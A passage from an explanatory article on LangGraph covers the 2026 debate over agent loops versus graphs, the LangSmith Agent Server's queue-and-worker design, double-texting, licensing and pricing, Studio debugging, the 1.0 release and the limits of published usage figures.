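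Chase conceded that a plain loop is enough when a model has been trained extensively on the task, as with coding, but he expected most companies' work to be too specific for that. Customer support at Airbnb, for example, differs from customer support at Klarna. He predicted that most systems in production would combine fixed paths with model-directed steps.

### "Graph engineering" in July 2026

The argument resumed as a joke on 18 July 2026, when Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, asked on X, "Are we still talking loops or did we shift to graphs yet?" Hours later the engineer Hamel Husain published an article declaring "loop engineering" dead and "graph engineering" its successor. WiLine's *'Loop Engineering Is Dead'*, which reproduces several of the posts, also quotes the writer Louis-François Bouchard's view that neither the question nor the article was serious. Others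 took up the term "graph engineering" anyway, and competing definitions appeared within two days.

David Khourshid, who created a widely used state machine library, pointed out that a loop is already a graph, one whose path leads back to an earlier node. Chase asked whether graph engineering was "basically just langgraph". Runkle and Chase (2026) gave a fuller answer on 22 July in *3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph*. They recommend a graph when the work has a predictable structure, such as a compliance process that requires approval before any outside action, and recommend against one when the work is open-ended.

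Runkle and Chase's example of open-ended work is LangChain's own deep research agent, which searches many sources and writes a report. The company first built it as a fixed LangGraph workflow, then later replaced that with a looser loop in which the model does more of the planning. GPT Researcher, a popular open-source project, made the same change. Runkle and Chase give no measurements from before or after, but their account is somewhat more credible because it counts against the product they were promoting. Still, the admission did LangChain little harm, since GPT Researcher moved to Deep Agents, another LangChain product.

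Runkle and Chase think the new element is that a node can hold a whole agent. Early nodes held ordinary code or a single model call, but agents are now reliable enough to run inside a node. They describe a system that turns a request on Slack into a proposed change to LangChain's documentation. Ordinary code handles the Slack message and the project tracker, single model calls classify the request and combine the results, and two agents do the open-ended work on the documentation. The developer fixes the order of the stages, and the model decides how to do the work inside some of them.

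In his own post, Bouchard agreed that the structure was old and warned that agents checking other agents can produce "organized nonsense at scale". If a support desk's reviewing agent uses the same model and outdated refund policy as the agent it reviews, it may well approve that agent's wrong answer. An extra node helps only if it brings in outside evidence, such as a test result or the payment record.

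### Two papers from 2026

In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, Wei (2026) argues on theoretical grounds for fixing more of the route. Wei treats an agent as a scheduler, a program that picks the next task from a ready set of tasks whose requirements are complete. In an ordinary agent loop, Wei argues, the ready set never holds more than one task, and a model picks it by a process nobody can inspect. A graph can have several tasks ready at once and can enforce the order in which tasks run, for example by allowing tests to run only after a code change.

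Wei's proposed system, Graph Harness, lets the graph decide much more than LangGraph does. A planner writes an acyclic graph that cannot change while it runs. If a step fails, the system has to retry it, then try a local repair, and only then write a new plan. In Wei's illustrative example, a bug fix takes 11 turns in a loop and 6 rounds in the graph.

None of this has been tested. Wei built no working system and ran no live models, and the bug fix is an illustration that assumes ideal conditions. The example also exaggerates the benefit, because many models can request several tool calls in one reply, so a loop could run the two searches together. Wei did survey 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 used agent loops, which shows that loops are common but not that they work worse. In the same survey, Wei often saw graph-based systems get stuck repeating a failure.

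Wei's comparison with LangGraph wrongly lists LangGraph's nodes and edges as changeable during a run. `add_node` and `add_edge` change only the builder, not the compiled graph. The path and the number of workers can change during a run, but the set of nodes cannot. The criticism of unlimited retries is fairer, because LangGraph's default limit on super-steps is very high.

A LangGraph developer can set tighter limits without giving up cycles. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide to business processes, includes three example programs. The first turns a question such as "What is total revenue by region?" into a database query. If the query fails, the graph stores the error, counts the attempt and has the model write a better query. The run ends in failure when the attempts run out. The second program searches company documents and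 grades what it finds. If a user asks about a policy that does not exist, the program searches again until its retries run out, then reports that it has too little evidence instead of inventing an answer. The third pauses risky employment decisions for human review.

All three programs can run with live models or with prepared replies that give the same result each time. Pearson and colleagues did not aim to measure whether a graph produces better answers than a loop, and they call their comparison with other tools a selection guide rather than a ranking. Their examples also leave out supervisors and workers. They recommend LangGraph when a process must survive a pause, when failures need their own repair route, or when someone will later need to know which branch ran and why. They recommend plain code for a prompt followed by one tool call and an answer.

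## What did Studio, the hosted platform and version 1.0 add?

LangGraph runs inside whatever program calls it. If a customer's web request starts an agent, the simplest design keeps that request open until the agent finishes, but web hosts limit how long a request can last. Railway, a hosting company, allows up to 15 minutes if data keeps flowing, and closes a connection after 5 minutes without data. An agent that takes an hour to research a question needs another way to run.

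Railway's *Deploy an AI Agent with Async Workers* describes the usual solution. A web service puts each request in a queue, and separate worker programs take jobs from the queue and run the agent. The free LangGraph library can run inside those workers, but the developer has to build and maintain the rest of the system. LangChain sells a ready-made version of this system.

### Four names for one product

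LangChain has renamed the product three times, so older tutorials use names that no longer appear on its price list.

| Name | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph Cloud | 27 June 2024 (closed beta) | Hosting on LangChain's own cloud |
| LangGraph Platform | Beta a few months later, general release on 14 May 2025 | Customers could also host it themselves |
| LangSmith Deployment | October 2025 | Only the name |
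| LangSmith Agent Server | Current name, date of change not published | Only the name, as far as LangChain's notice shows |

LangChain first offered LangGraph Cloud, its hosted platform, through a waiting list (*Announcing LangGraph v0.1 & LangGraph Cloud*, 2024), then opened a beta to paying customers (*LangGraph Cloud is available in open beta*). It later added self-hosting because some customers could not use the hosted service, either because their data had to stay on their own systems or because their agents needed access to internal software (*LangGraph Platform in beta*). By the general release, nearly 400 companies had used the platform to put agents into production, according to LangChain's *LangGraph Platform is now Generally Available* (2025).

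The October 2025 change moved the product under LangSmith, LangChain's commercial suite for testing, monitoring and running agents. Prices and contracts stayed the same, according to LangChain's *Product naming changes*. LangChain now calls the product Agent Server, although some of its pages still use the old name.

### One background run, from request to result

Agent Server consists of API servers, which handle requests, and queue workers, which run the agents. They share a PostgreSQL database and Redis, a fast in-memory data store. Suppose a support manager asks for a report on the month's late deliveries, which takes the agent 20 minutes:

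1. The manager's browser sends the request to an API server, which saves a pending run in PostgreSQL. The manager can now close the page.
2. The API server puts a marker in Redis to wake a worker. The marker contains no details of the run, so the worker reads those from PostgreSQL.
3. The worker takes a lease on the run, loads the graph and executes it, saving checkpoints to PostgreSQL along the way.
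4. The worker sends partial output through Redis. If the manager has the page open, the API server forwards the output to it.
5. The worker records that the run has finished and becomes free for another. The server can then notify the company's application, or the application can ask for the result through an address called `/join`, which replies once the run is complete.

By default, each worker handles up to ten runs at once. To find the number of workers needed, LangChain's *Configure LangSmith Agent Server for scale* multiplies the runs arriving per second by the average run length in seconds, then divides by the number of runs each worker can handle at once. If managers request 100 of these reports an hour at a steady rate, about 33 are in progress at any time, and the company needs four workers. LangChain recommends a higher limit for agents that mostly wait for outside services, as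 many do while a model writes its reply.

The formula assumes steady traffic. If all 100 requests arrive at nine o'clock, four workers start 40 of them and leave 60 waiting. LangChain's *LangSmith data plane* describes an autoscaler that targets ten pending runs per worker, so it would raise the number of workers to ten. It waits 30 minutes before removing any workers, in case demand returns. Companies that host the server themselves have to turn autoscaling on.

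The server also provides some of what Temporal's engineers found missing from checkpoints alone. If a worker dies, the saved run is still in the database, and another worker can continue it from the latest checkpoint. But LangChain documents the server's automatic retries only for temporary PostgreSQL errors, with at most three attempts per run. If the model's provider has an outage, the run fails unless the developer has written the graph to handle it.

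### When a second message arrives

The server allows only one run at a time on each thread, since two runs could overwrite each other's state. This is a problem when a customer writes "Cancel order 12" and then, before the agent has finished, "Sorry, I meant 13". LangChain calls this double-texting. The developer can have the server refuse the second message, hold it until the first run ends, stop the first run and continue from where it got to, or stop the first run and discard its work. As with a replay, discarding the work does not undo outside effects, so order 12 stays cancelled if the agent has already cancelled it.

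The server can also start runs on a schedule, such as a summary every morning. A more recent addition lets developers give conversations priorities from -5 to 5, so that when every worker is busy, a waiting customer can go ahead of an overnight report. A competent team could build these conveniences itself. LangChain acknowledges this in its comparison of the library with the platform, which lists queues and retries as "self-managed" for library users.

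### What is free and what needs a licence

The LangGraph library, including the graph runtime, checkpointers and interrupts, has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Agent Server is a commercial product that checks for a valid key, even when it runs on a customer's own machines.

| Option | Who runs the agents | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Library alone | The developer | No payment to LangChain, but the developer supplies the queue and workers |
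| Cloud | LangChain | Plus or Enterprise plan |
| Hybrid | The customer, with LangChain managing deployments | Enterprise plan, as of May 2025 |
| Self-hosted | The customer, including the management software | Enterprise plan |
| Standalone server | The customer, without the management software | LangSmith licence |

The Plus plan costs $39 per person per month and includes one small server. LangChain charges for additional cloud servers based on the computing and database resources they request. The free Developer plan does not include Agent Server, according to LangChain's current price list. Small users had better terms in the past. When LangGraph Platform entered beta, a company could host a limited version itself and run up to a million nodes for free, and in May 2025 the free plan still allowed 100,000 nodes a month.

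The choice of hosting also affects privacy. On LangChain's cloud, the server must send traces (step-by-step logs of each run) to LangSmith, but hybrid and self-hosted customers can turn this off. Most self-hosted servers still report usage to LangChain for billing, though customers with a licence for isolated networks report their own usage.

A team can move a graph off the server later, but it has to add a checkpointer and store, because the server attaches its own and LangChain tells developers not to configure these in the graph. The team also has to replace any scheduling or double-texting rules it relied on. With a wrapper, the server can also run agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK or CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents.

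### Studio: seeing and changing a run

LangGraph Studio is a visual tool for debugging agents. It was first available as part of LangGraph Cloud, and LangChain noticed that developers were deploying graphs there only to use Studio. On 1 August 2024, LangChain released a desktop version in open beta for Macs with Apple silicon (LangChain, *LangGraph Studio*, 2024). Anyone with a LangSmith account, including a free one, could use it.

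LangChain renamed LangGraph Studio to LangSmith Studio in October 2025. It now works with graphs on the developer's computer as well as deployed ones, according to LangChain's *LangSmith Studio*. Graph mode shows every node and intermediate state. Chat mode hides most of this detail and suits colleagues who only want to try the agent, but it requires a graph that stores its messages in LangChain's standard format. On LangChain's cloud, users can also have Studio draft an agent from a description, without writing code.

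Take the document-search agent that first looked for "time off" when an employee asked about parental leave. Studio draws its two nodes, `model` and `tools`, with arrows between them. LangChain's *How to use Studio* gives the controls a developer would use to investigate:

1. The developer enters the question in a form that Studio builds from the graph's declared state, sets a breakpoint before `tools` and clicks **Submit**. The run pauses with the model's poor search request on the screen.
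2. The developer clicks **Edit node state** next to `model`, changes the search to "parental leave policy" and clicks **Fork**. Studio starts a new branch from that checkpoint.
3. If the branch produces the right answer, the document search works and the model's wording was at fault. The developer opens that model call in the Playground, a screen for testing a single call, and tries different instructions without running the rest of the agent.
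4. The developer copies the better instructions into the code and runs the agent again.

Studio can also run the agent on a saved set of questions, which is a better test of whether the new instructions help than one good answer, which may be luck. The **Re-run from here** button repeats a run from a chosen checkpoint without editing the state, for testing other changes such as a different configuration of the same agent.

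Studio lets users easily edit threads, including those on a deployed server, so a company that relies on approval steps should restrict access to Studio on its live system.

### Version 1.0

LangChain called version 0.1, released in June 2024, stable, but the version number gave users little assurance about compatibility. *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones* (Runkle, 2025) announced version 1.0 of both libraries on 22 October 2025 and committed the company to making no breaking changes before 2.0. The Python package had been available since 17 October.

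Version 1.0 changed LangGraph itself very little, and existing graphs continued to work. Runkle lists automatic saving, resumable work and human approval among the reasons to use 1.0, but LangChain had advertised all three in June 2024. The one notable change was the deprecation of `langgraph.prebuilt`, a module that included `create_react_agent`, a function for building a standard agent without defining any nodes or edges. The function still works, but LangChain recommends replacing it with `create_agent`, which is part of the LangChain library.

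The document-search agent, which took about thirty lines as a graph, now takes a few:

```python
from langchain.agents import create_agent

agent = create_agent(
    model="openai:gpt-5",
    tools=[search],
    system_prompt="Answer questions from the staff documents.",
)
```

`create_agent` uses LangGraph to run the same loop as the hand-built version. When LangChain released test versions that September, it explained that most agents had come to follow this pattern, while the rest needed completely custom designs (LangChain, 2025). It therefore made the common loop the centre of its older library and recommended LangGraph for everything else.

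`create_agent` gives developers more control than AgentExecutor did because it supports middleware, which is code that runs at set points in the agent's loop. Built-in middleware can pause for approval before a tool call, summarise a conversation that has grown too long, or remove personal details such as phone numbers before the text reaches the model. A company that wants a simple assistant with an approval step may therefore not need to build its own graph. It would still want LangGraph if every refund had to pass through a fraud check and then one of several repair routes. An agent made with `create_agent` can also serve as a node in a larger graph.

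The changes mostly disrupted users of the LangChain library, which moved its older chains and agents to a separate package, `langchain-classic`, and dropped support for Python 3.9. LangGraph users who relied on `create_react_agent` have had time to switch, because LangGraph 1.2.24 still installs the package that contains it.

### Since 1.0

Version 1.1 followed on 10 March 2026 and 1.2 on 12 May. By 20 November, LangChain had published 47 stable releases of the Python library since 1.0, 25 of them in the 1.2 series, or about one a week since May. Teams that run LangGraph in production should therefore pin the version they use and test before upgrading, even with the compatibility promise.

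The largest additions have concerned saved work. Version 1.2 added DeltaChannel and planned shutdowns, and later releases added typed and strict answers to interrupts. The hosted server now supports strict answers too, but this requires version 1.2.20 of the Python library or 1.7.0 of the JavaScript one.

LangChain has put more of its effort into products built on LangGraph. Deep Agents is an open-source harness, meaning a ready-made set of tools and instructions around a model. It adds a planning tool, a virtual file system for notes and results, and the ability to create subagents (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment*). It is meant for long, open-ended work, which LangChain now considers a poor fit for a fixed graph. LangChain says Managed Deep Agents, the hosted version, is for teams that do not want to set up their own server.

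| Product | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Nodes, edges and state |
| LangChain's `create_agent` | A model, tools, instructions and optional middleware |
| Deep Agents | Much the same, with planning, files and subagents already included |
| Managed Deep Agents | The agent's design, while LangChain runs it |

A developer using any of the last three may never write a graph, but LangGraph still saves the state and schedules the steps underneath. Its success therefore doesn't depend on whether developers like drawing graphs. Knowing how it works is still useful to them, because a duplicate email after an interrupt has the same cause in a ready-made agent as in a hand-built one.

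### How many people use it?

No published figure measures LangGraph's use well. The most common one is 90 million downloads a month, which Runkle gave in October 2025 for LangChain and LangGraph together. Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, attributed the same 90 million to LangChain alone. Deutscher still cited the figure in November 2026, noting that it dated from the previous funding round.

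Downloads also greatly overstate the number of users. An automated test system may download a package every time a programmer changes a line of code, so one team can account for thousands of downloads a month. Adding the two libraries' downloads together counts some installations twice, because LangChain 1.0 needs LangGraph and installs it automatically. For the same reason, a separate count for LangGraph would include many developers who only call LangChain's `create_agent`.

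LangChain names Klarna, Uber, LinkedIn and J.P. Morgan among LangGraph's users, but the list doesn't show how much of their work depends on it. Nearly 400 companies had deployed agents by May 2025. That figure is a more specific measure, though it is old and omits everyone who runs the library on their own.

In November 2026 LangChain reported that more than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith. Dina (2026) notes in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* that LangSmith works with any framework or model, so this count can include companies that don't use LangGraph, such as one that only monitors an agent built with OpenAI's tools.

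LangChain will put the $300 million it raised that month into LangSmith, which is also its source of revenue. The free library brings developers to the company, and the paid products support the library's development. LangChain therefore has a reason to keep LangGraph reliable, but less reason to add a free job queue that would compete with Agent Server.
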